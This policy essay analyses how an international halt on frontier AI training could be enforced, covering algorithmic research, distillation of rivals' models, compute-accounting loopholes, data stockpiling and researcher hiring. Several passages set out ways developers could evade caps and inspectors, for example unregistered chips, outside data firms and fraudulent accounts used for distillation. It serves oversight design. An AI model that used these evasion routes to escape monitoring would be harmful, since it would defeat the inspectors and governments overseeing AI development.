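Untested methods are still useful to a developer planning a breakout. Suppose it leaves the halt with ten untested methods and tests each with 10^25 FLOP. On 100,000 H100s, the tests take 29 days. If the methods that work together double efficiency, the forbidden run takes 145 days instead of 290. The whole breakout, including the tests, takes 174 days, so the research saves almost four months. But the tests give other parties an extra month's warning.

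Better methods also shrink the training runs that inspectors have to detect. Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, as measured by how well the models predict unseen text, mostly in fields Magic prioritizes, such as code and research papers. The run used roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as much as GPT-3, and cost about $0.5 million. DeepSeek's run would have been well above MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, but Magic's would have been allowed with approval.

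The MIRI draft lets up to 16 H100s go unregistered. At the speed MIRI's figures imply, that many could do a run of that size in about 16 weeks. Without approval the run would be a breach, but inspectors would have little chance of finding it. Magic's gains came from tens of separate changes, and Magic needed a series of larger runs to get them right. Someone who stole or bought the finished recipe could skip most of those runs.

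### Thinking, testing, publishing and applying

A halt could forbid AI agents to work on training methods. An agent's thinking is a computing job that runs on chips, so inspectors could at least look for violations on the chips they monitor. A rule against people thinking about better training methods would be pointless, because no inspector could check whether they were complying.

A small test counts as preparation unless the agreement forbids it. Like the hydronuclear experiments at Los Alamos, it can serve safety and still keep a team in practice for forbidden work. It would be lawful by the standard of the Danube case, because the developer can still decide not to train the larger model. But that standard suits buildings better than knowledge. A developer that switches off its chips still knows the training method, just as Iran still knew what it had learned about centrifuges.

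Publishing a method is an odd kind of defection, because the developer gives its rivals the same benefit and may even end up worse off if it was ahead. Publication harms the halt as a whole because it shortens everyone's breakout time, including that of countries that never joined. An agreement meant to prevent this has to forbid publication explicitly, as MIRI's draft does for prohibited research.

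Developers may also apply a finding to an existing model to make it cheaper to run. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This benefits customers, and the model need not become more capable. But a developer that halves the cost of serving its customers can use the spare chips to run AI researchers. Treating the cheaper method as a violation would be hard to justify. Inspectors would do better to check how the developer uses the freed chips.

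### An interpretability result that speeds up training

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and it is used in safety mainly to check whether a model is reasoning as its developers intended. Suppose a team studying a small model finds that many of its parts do the same job. This finding makes the model easier to audit, and it could also make it possible to train similar models with 20 percent less compute.

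The team has done nothing wrong if defection is judged by intention, because it was looking for a way to audit models. But another team at the same company may read the result and add it to the code for the next large training run. The company then intends to use the same finding for training, and the only evidence of that change may be an internal message.

An effect test does not depend on motive. If the saving holds for large models, the 290-day run shrinks to 232 days, a gain equal to about three months of progress at 2.5-fold a year. But nobody knows whether it holds. The saving might disappear in a larger model or grow, as the transformer's did. An auditor could extrapolate from permitted runs, but finding out for certain would require a training run that the halt forbids.

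A publication test is based on who benefits from the research. Under the AI Futures Project's rule for safety research, the company would have to publish, which would bring every party 58 days closer to the forbidden model. If the company kept the whole result secret, other developers would not get a useful auditing method, and only the company would be able to train faster.

The three tests disagree because they all try to classify the finding. The company's next actions are easier to judge. It could publish the auditing method, report the training method confidentially to the halt's authorities and leave it out of its own code. Nobody could reasonably call that defection. If it said nothing and rewrote its training code to use the training method, it would be preparing for a large run, whatever the original team intended. The company will not always be able to separate the two methods,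 because a competent reader may be able to work out the training method from the auditing method.

### Whether to ban the research

The main reason to ban algorithmic research is that better methods let developers train more capable models under a fixed compute cap. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, then after two years a run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 10^26 FLOP at the start. Barnett thinks even strict compute caps are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and wants to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions. A ban would help even without perfect detection, because most researchers and nearly all large companies would obey the law.

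But a ban also makes secret research more valuable, and small experiments are the kind of research that inspectors are least able to find. A country that runs them in secret gains little over its rivals if everyone is allowed to run them. If its rivals have stopped, two years of secret work could give it a sixfold lead in efficiency, assuming efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year.

It would also make progress harder to measure. To adjust the cap, the authorities need to know how fast methods are improving. They can learn a lot about this from open papers and public contests like the speedrun, but they would learn nothing from research that continued in secret. Safety research would suffer too, because people who study how models learn would have to worry that a useful result might be illegal.

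Governments could instead allow the research and limit the models it produces. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a cap on FLOP, such a limit would not loosen as methods improved, because a more efficient method would reach it with less compute.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss has drawbacks as a limit. A loss limit would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss does not measure, as Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Developers could also use the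 waiting time to find better training methods. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' losses are hard to compare because they depend on the training data and on how each company divides text into units.

For a halt of about a year, it is probably better to leave small-scale research unrestricted. The authorities could require approval for larger tests and lower the cap as published methods improved. Restrictions are easier to justify in a longer halt, especially if efficiency is growing tenfold a year, because the cap might then have to fall too low for inspectors to enforce. It would make sense to restrict research by AI agents first, because agents can run far more experiments than people can and, as Scher points out, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring human researchers.

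## Distilling a rival's model

A developer that falls behind during a halt can buy answers from a rival's stronger model, if one is on sale, and train its own model on them instead of rediscovering the rival's methods. This is called distillation, and researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but by autumn 2026 the American and Chinese governments were openly arguing about Chinese companies distilling American models.

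### From answers to a trained model

The developer first sends the teacher many questions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, in which Reuters found several such projects. In one from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

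The developer then removes answers that are wrong or badly written. Alibaba researchers, for example, refined and scored answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o before training smaller models on them.

Finally, the student learns to predict the teacher's answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training minimises the sum of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A token the student gave a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61 to the sum, and one it gave 0.8 adds 0.22. The original technique, from 2015, compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models because the companies don't reveal those probabilities, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

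A student model can learn much more from a teacher's reasoning than from its final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model on the output of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On a set of school mathematics problems, the student scored 0.76 percent before training, 3.43 percent after training on only questions and answers, and 52 to 55 percent when the reasoning was included. A score below 1 percent suggests that the untrained model could not format its answers properly, so part of this gain may come from learning the format rather than mathematics. On harder problems, training on answers alone raised the score from 1 to 11 percent, and including the reasoning raised it only to between 12 and 16 percent.

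The student's size also limits what it can learn. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a procedure that called a model up to 85 times per problem. A student with 1.7 billion parameters performed worse than this teacher under every training setting tested, while one with 4 billion outperformed it.

Distillation takes much less compute than original training. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports 9.8 hours on an H100 for a simple version and 196.8 hours for a version where the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them. At the chip speed assumed for the breakout times, these runs use about 1.4 × 10^19 and 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, a run 35 times as large as the second would not need permission.

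Some capability can pass to a student model without any training, so limits on training would not cover this kind of transfer. In *D-Skill* (2026), an AI system compared how a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model attempted the same tasks, then wrote a document of lessons for the weaker model to read. This closed 83 percent of the gap between them on spreadsheet tasks and 95 percent on simulated household tasks, at a one-time cost of $3.28 and $1.51 respectively.

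### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. It accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' capabilities and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Eleven days later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company said that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

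| Developer | Exchanges | Capabilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, avoiding politically sensitive content |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, operating computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to them by comparing network addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

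A single request for distillation can look like any other, so Anthropic looks for patterns, such as many very similar requests from accounts that seem to be working together. But a legitimate customer who tests software or grades essays may also send thousands of similar requests. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April that the leading companies had "mixed success" with their defences and had to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

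The US government gradually took up the companies' complaint. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation in April but doubted that the abilities they gained would last. In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

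On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation: the three Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It called distillation the core of their strategy and advised American companies to watch for unusual use, share information and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers.

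The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models. In at least one clear example, the American company Thinking Machines used answers from a Moonshot model to begin the post-training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot had released its model for anyone to use.

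Outsiders cannot check most of the advisory, and some of its dates conflict with model release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they came out in August and September 2025. It also says that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert had concluded from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on that model. The companies' own logs contain the evidence that could settle this.

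### How much the students gained

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

Lambert's estimates suggest the effect varied widely. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. The other two campaigns might have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model. By comparison, Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, used 20 billion tokens at the corresponding stage of training.

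Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the larger gains come from reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek had already trained one reasoning model this way without that starting point, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that trains on other models' output, so the view is informed but hardly neutral. Lambert also thinks distillation is becoming less important, and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

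Distillation therefore seems to help a developer more by saving time and money than by providing abilities it could never have built. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for the smaller independent companies. Nobody has a good estimate of how many months it would delay them.

### Catching up with a frozen frontier

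Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this lag, which measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. During a halt, the catch-up time is the figure that matters. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Catching up could take longer than the lag partly because many followers have far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

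During a halt, followers would have no newer models to copy, so distillation would help them less as they approached the frontier. But they could keep querying the same teacher model for years. A rule that made leading companies use all their compute to serve customers would also make more of the teacher's answers available to buy.

A follower that only catches up does not raise the highest capability in the world, but a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. A follower that added its own reinforcement learning might likewise surpass the frozen frontier while staying under a cap on FLOP.

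Catching up also increases the number of parties that could break out. Suppose each party at the frontier has a 5 percent chance of abandoning the halt in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with two parties and about 34 percent with eight. The leader also has less time to respond than it was counting on, an effect Gan's model includes as part of diffusion.

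However, distilling a rival's model does not give a developer the chips for a forbidden run. The distilled model could do AI research and find better algorithms that shorten such a run, but catching up is still most dangerous when the follower already has a large stock of chips.

Whether distilling a rival's model counts as defection depends on what the parties agreed to freeze. If they set one capability limit for everyone, the agreement allows a follower to reach it. If the leader joined only because its lead would protect it against cheating, catching up removes that protection, and the leader should insist on a written rule against it. But China would probably reject a rule that kept it permanently behind, just as it would have reason to reject a permanent freeze on chip stocks. A more acceptable agreement would treat catching up as preparation, allow it up to the common limit, and require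 developers to submit their models for testing.

### Whose model is the teacher?

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widely used in the post-training of the year's frontier models. A halt could permit a company to distil its own lawful model into a smaller one, because this gives it a cheaper product and no new capability. But a company could also have a model attempt each problem many times, then train the same model on the best attempts. Beren says this works, though it uses a lot of compute. Repeated rounds could raise the frontier, so they should count as further training of the model.

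A rival's permission removes the commercial dispute over distillation but may make the problem for the halt worse. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, but they can make exceptions. During a halt, a leading company could license its model's output to a developer in a country outside the agreement, and that developer could then continue past the limit. The agreement itself would have to forbid such licences, because neither company would have a reason to complain.

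Distilling a rival's model against the rival's terms of service breaks a contract, but it breaches a halt only if the halt has a rule against it. Governments should not let those terms define a treaty violation, because distillation as such is not illegal and a company can change its terms whenever it likes. If governments want to ban distillation, they also need a way to examine the evidence. Inspectors in Iran took their own measurements, but in a distillation case the accuser holds the logs. It might have to show them to an independent body, with customers' private data removed.

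When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run the model. A distiller then needs no account, leaves the developer no record of its questions, and can see the model's probabilities for every token. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the closed frontier on average, according to Epoch AI. If a halt allowed their developers to catch up and keep releasing models, anyone would soon be able to distill from a model close to the frontier. Controlling the release of such a model would be far more practical than trying to find everyone who distilled from it.

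### Counting the teacher's compute

Distillation also makes a cap on training compute harder to apply. Suppose a developer trains an existing model with 30 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens from a teacher model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP in total. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so if the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token, generating the training data takes another 5 × 10^22 FLOP. If training the teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the student benefits from a training run about 10,000 times larger than its own.

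*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute used to train a teacher model. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million left out DeepSeek-R1, the model from which it learned. The US advisory also calls the figure misleading, but for leaving out the cost of data from American models. Even without distillation, the final training run uses only part of a project's compute. Epoch AI found that final runs account for a minority of research compute at all three companies it examined, including MiniMax and Z.ai.

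Under their principles, a developer that queries a closed model estimates the compute used to answer. It does not count the compute behind models or data that others have released for free. The same student would then have very different totals:

| Source of the answers | Compute counted (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The developer's own teacher | 5 × 10^26 |
| Queries to a rival's closed model | 9.5 × 10^22 |
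| Another developer's open-weight model, run on the student's developer's chips | 9.5 × 10^22 |
| A free public collection of answers | 4.5 × 10^22 |

The last three are below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, while the first is 5,000 times above it. Casper and colleagues were writing about the thresholds at which laws impose extra oversight, and their exemption makes sense there because everyone already has access to free models. In a halt, the exemption would make copying someone else's frontier model appear to take far less compute than copying one's own. To close one gap, they suggest counting anything the same developer had released within the previous six months, so that it could not exempt half-finished work by publishing it.

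*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes two other solutions. One is to regulate the student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold. That would be a modest burden under a law that requires reports, but under a halt it could forbid a hospital from training a tiny model on a few thousand of Claude's answers. The other is to make the threshold ten times lower for distilled models, since distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. In our example, the limit would fall to 10^22 FLOP and the student would exceed it. But the savings in the studies the paper cites range from 2.5-fold to 50-fold, so a single correction would be too strict for some models and too loose for others.

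Any rule that counts the teacher's training has practical problems too. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a student's developer may not know what to report. If ten students learn from one teacher, their reports will count the teacher's training compute ten times. AI-written text is also widespread online, so almost any new model inherits something from earlier ones. Even researchers with no reason to hide their compute struggle to account for it. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), for example, leaves the compute used to generate the teacher's answers out of its main comparison because it differs too much between methods.

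Money may be easier to trace than compute. Casper and colleagues recommend a separate limit on spending, because auditors can check what a developer paid for queries even when nobody knows how much compute the queries used. This would help with declared purchases, but not with fraudulent accounts.

In the most serious case, which Pistillo and Villalobos describe, a developer secretly trains a model above the threshold (the teacher), never releases it, and distils it into a smaller model that it can sell (the student). In a halt, training the teacher would already be a breach, and selling the student would let the developer profit from that breach openly. But if the student performed much better than its declared teachers and training could explain, inspectors would have a reason to look for an undeclared training run.

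## Collecting data and hiring researchers

During a halt, a developer can still gather training material without using a rival's model. Its customers supply some every day, and its own models can generate more. It can also hire people who already know how to use that material. These are ordinary activities for an AI company, so a rule against them would be hard to write, and companies could easily resent it.

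### What a developer could store up

Customer conversations show what people ask for and where a model fails. Records of AI agents at work are more useful for training better agents, because they contain each command, its result and often whether the job succeeded. A developer can also write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, such as a broken program with tests that pass once a model has repaired it. It can also generate text and worked solutions with its own models and discard whatever fails a check.

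Some of this data stays useful longer than the rest. In reinforcement learning, a model learns mostly from its own attempts, so recorded attempts by an older model are less useful to a newer one. Practice tasks stay useful until models can solve them all. Generated text normally loses value whenever a new model appears that could write better text. No better model appears during a halt, so text generated at the start is still useful to the developer at the end.

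Suppose the forbidden model needs 10^27 FLOP of training, as in the earlier examples, and another quarter of that to generate its training material. On 100,000 H100s, both jobs take about 363 days. If the developer generates the material during the halt, only 290 days of training remain afterward. The material is easy to hide because a trillion tokens of plain text take up roughly four terabytes, which fit on one hard drive.

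A halt defined by training runs would not cover collecting data or hiring researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so using a finished model to generate text is not a training run. However, the draft agreement includes data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so a developer would need approval to use a new way of generating data in a run above 10^22 FLOP. The developer might already have the data by then.

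In Patel and Han's small models, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 each year. At that rate, two years of work on data would shorten the 290-day run to about 127 days. Their figure is for published datasets, though, and private records of agents at work could save more or less compute.

Prices are harder to interpret. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that in 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The deal gave Meta a 49 percent stake and brought over Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team, so Meta was paying for people as well as data.

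### Loopholes and proposed bans

The AI Futures Project's strictest option reserves all compute for outside customers. The project considers early data generation one of this option's biggest weaknesses, because a company could generate data now and train on it later.

An outside firm could generate the training data. It would buy access like any other customer, have the model write text or attempt practice tasks, grade the results and send the good ones back to the company. Suppose the company must use 70 percent of its compute for customers and may use 5 percent for improving capabilities. If the data firm accounts for 10 of the 70 points, the company is devoting 15 percent to capabilities, three times its allowance. The company could also skip the outside firm and train on its logs from serving genuine customers.

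The project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or any other data they retain from serving customers. Auditors with about the same access as employees would check that the customers were real and that each company was keeping these promises.

The bans would work better in a slowdown, when companies are still training, than in a complete halt. A company that isn't training anything can keep its logs and wait for the rule to lapse. Governments could require companies to delete logs after, say, 90 days, but companies also use them to investigate misuse, including distillation by rivals. An auditor could hold the older logs instead, though nobody could be sure the company had not kept a copy.

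The ban on purchases also doesn't cover practice tasks written by people. A company that owned its data supplier might argue that it was not buying from outside. The rule would have to cover subsidiaries and part-owned firms, as well as swaps that involve no money.

Scher suggests checking data when someone trains a model on it. An agreement could limit how much of the data is AI-generated, which models may generate it, or which subjects it covers, and inspectors could look for AI-written text. Inspectors then wouldn't have to find every hard drive that holds data. But the methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready for use, and a party that abandons the halt won't submit its data for inspection.

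### How many people can advance the frontier

MIRI's team counted 2,708 contributors that six developers had named for their models, from 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Anthropic, xAI and some others don't publish enough detail to count, so the team estimated about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. It thinks the number of people critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, put the number of people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" at "sub-150".

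Luan's figure is one executive's impression, and contributor lists include people who did minor work. But if he is roughly right, a company that hires ten of these people gets at least 7 percent of the world's supply. The authorities could follow 150 careers without screening millions of engineers. This advantage will shrink as AI systems take over more research, because a company with good agents may be able to prepare for a large run without hiring anyone.

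### Meta's hires and the moves of 2026

Meta's recruitment in 2025 shows how quickly expertise can move when nothing restricts it. The company had released its Llama 4 model to a poor reception and was building a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. At the start of July it announced recruits including seven researchers from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic, as Jackson (2025) reported in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*. The total soon reached at least 16, ten of them from OpenAI. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) profiled many of the recruits:

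| Recruit | Previous employer | Earlier work | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | Co-created ChatGPT and GPT-4 | None given |
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Co-created o1, its first reasoning model | None given |
| Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai | OpenAI | Helped launch its Zurich office | $100 million signing bonus, which Beyer called "fake news" |
| Ruoming Pang | Apple | Led the team behind its foundation model | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
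| Matt Deitke | Allen Institute for AI | Started the Molmo chatbot | $250 million over four years |

The largest figures are disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million (Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025)). The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025) cites a Wired report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was reportedly offered up to $1.5 billion, which Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous". Many packages consisted largely of stock options, which could lose most of their value.

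Recruits may not take code or documents with them, but they inevitably bring their experience. Bansal had helped build o1, a reasoning model, when Meta offered none to the public. Knowing which methods failed may be as useful as knowing which worked. In the earlier example of a breakout, a developer spent 29 days testing ten methods at scale. A recruit who had watched a rival test the same ten could save the developer most of that time. The rival loses much less than the recruiter gains, because its remaining staff still know how its models work, as Bansal's former colleagues do with o1.

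A limit on headcount would have missed Meta's recruiting drive. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company cut about 600 roles from its FAIR research group and AI infrastructure units in October 2025, a few months after hiring some of the most sought-after researchers in the field.

Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June 2026, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic the same week (Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026)). Two more researchers with key roles in Gemini, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic that year. Google had earlier paid $2.7 billion in a deal partly meant to bring Shazeer back (Ammon News' *AI researchers continue to leave Google for its rivals* (2026)).

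In August, Jeff Dean, one of Google's early leaders in AI, left to found a company with several top researchers. According to The Week's *Google* (2026), Google's parent company, Alphabet, helped fund it. This kind of move could be worse for a halt than a move between rivals, because an agreement among existing companies would not bind one founded a month later. A law or a treaty between states could.

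### Limiting skills at Versailles

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles was meant to limit how many Germans had military training. It cut the army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, and abolished conscription. Ordinary soldiers had to serve 12 years and new officers 25, and no more than 5 percent could leave early in any year. Germany also had to keep universities and shooting clubs out of military matters and stop its citizens from going abroad to train foreign forces.

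The long terms were meant to prevent Germany from building a trained reserve. An army of 100,000 soldiers who each serve for one year trains a million men in a decade, but with 12-year terms only about 83,000 complete their service in that time.

Germany got around the limit on the size of its army partly by training its soldiers better. Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, had men prepare for ranks above their own so that they could later lead a much larger force. Germany also breached the treaty outright. Unofficial labour units gave short military training to thousands of extra men, and German pilots and tank crews trained at secret schools in the Soviet Union. When Hitler brought back conscription in 1935, the small professional army supplied many of the officers and sergeants for the new one.

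A cap on the number of AI researchers would have the same weakness. A company allowed to employ only 100 would keep its best 100 and give each of them more AI agents. If those researchers stayed for years, the company would also have the experienced team it would need to restart quickly.

### Paying scientists to do other work

After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists already had dangerous skills, and many had gone months without pay. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up a centre in Moscow that would fund civilian projects for them (NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*). A sister centre followed in Ukraine. By 2010 the Moscow centre had allocated $836 million, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010), and the Ukrainian one later reached $470 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from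 nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026).

The evidence that such payments work is encouraging but indirect. Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* found that about a fifth of the Russian scientists it surveyed would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and that those who had received Western grants were less willing. But people may not do what they say in a survey, and governments had little idea where many of the scientists went. For example, about 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons organisation emigrated, and nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern (Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*).

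Payments can also keep a weapons programme going. A separate programme run by the US Energy Department helped Russian institutes hire and retain younger scientists, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined projects involving about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half of the scientists did not claim any weapons experience. In an AI halt, a grant for safety research could keep a frontier team together, or go mainly to people who had never been able to train a frontier model.

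AI researchers would cost far more to redirect. In 2010 the Moscow centre gave $25.5 million to over 11,000 scientists, or about $2,300 each. Deitke's reported package would have paid for nearly ten years of such grants. If 150 researchers each received as much as Deitke, it would cost about $9.4 billion a year. Governments or companies could afford that, since it is less than 5 percent of the $205 billion that Google planned to spend in 2026. A halt would also probably lower the market price of these skills.

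The funding would also have to last as long as the danger. As Russia's economy recovered, it came to regard the Moscow centre as obsolete, and in 2010 it announced its withdrawal (The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*). The centre moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. In January 2026 the United States ordered its own withdrawal from the Ukrainian centre.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to stop hiring

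AI companies could slow the spread of expertise by promising not to recruit each other's staff, but in the United States this would probably be illegal. In 2010 the Justice Department settled a case against Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, which had agreed in various pairs not to cold-call each other's employees. The department argued that such agreements were unlawful in themselves, because they suppressed competition for workers and were broader than any joint project required. The settlement banned the companies for five years from making similar agreements. Four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees.

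An agreement to restrict hiring can be lawful if it is reasonably necessary for a legitimate collaboration. AI companies might argue that a hiring freeze is necessary for a pause, but the pause itself might break antitrust law. As with a pause, a company that stopped hiring on its own would run little antitrust risk, and a general freeze would be much safer under a statute.

Even a lawful freeze would put much of the burden on researchers, who would lose their main source of bargaining power. Many of them work in California, where most contracts that bar someone from joining a competitor are unenforceable. Companies could instead pay departing researchers to take several months off before starting at a rival. If researchers were free to refuse, this would delay the spread of recent knowledge without trapping anyone in a job.

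States would face similar limits. *Article IX* on the website If Anyone Builds It, another version of the MIRI draft, suggests monitoring the whereabouts and jobs of former AI researchers. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, though states may restrict this right by law where national security requires. A reporting duty would be easier to justify under that standard than a travel ban on everyone who had ever trained a large model.

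### Ordinary and unusual rates

Since companies hire people and collect data all the time, an inspector has to look for changes in the rate. Suppose a developer normally hires two researchers a quarter from one rival and then hires ten. If people moved independently at the usual rate, the developer would hire ten or more in only about one quarter in 20,000.

Researchers often move in groups. Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai had all come to OpenAI from DeepMind before Meta recruited them. A halt would also lead people to leave companies that no longer had large models to train. A burst of hiring therefore justifies questions about what the new team is doing, but it is weak evidence of a plan to break out of the halt. The hiring is more worrying if the recruits specialize in large training runs and their new employer is also adding chips.

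The amount of data a company holds can mislead inspectors, because conversation logs grow whenever the company gains customers. Generating text that no customer requested is more suspicious, but it may not take long. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters at a tenth of their training speed, 100,000 H100s could generate about 1.7 trillion tokens in a day. That is more than 80 times what the open model Olmo 3 used in one stage of its post-training. Much of the text might be useless, but one day is only about 1 percent of a quarter's compute, so it would barely change the quarterly total.

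The parties could allow developers to generate data for declared purposes, such as testing a product, and treat a large undeclared job as a breach. Auditors would need records of individual computing jobs to check this. For hiring, the parties could require companies to report within a week when they recruit any of the few hundred people who have led frontier training work. Companies would be free to hire if they filed these reports, but concealing a new pre-training team would be a breach even if the team had not yet trained anything.

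## The AI companies' slowdown of autumn 2026

In the second half of 2026, the leading American AI companies put off some training runs, held back some models and promised to let outsiders watch their work. These steps were voluntary and amounted to a slowdown at most. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it safely. Still, some of the promises were specific enough that people could dispute whether a company had kept them.

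### From February to November

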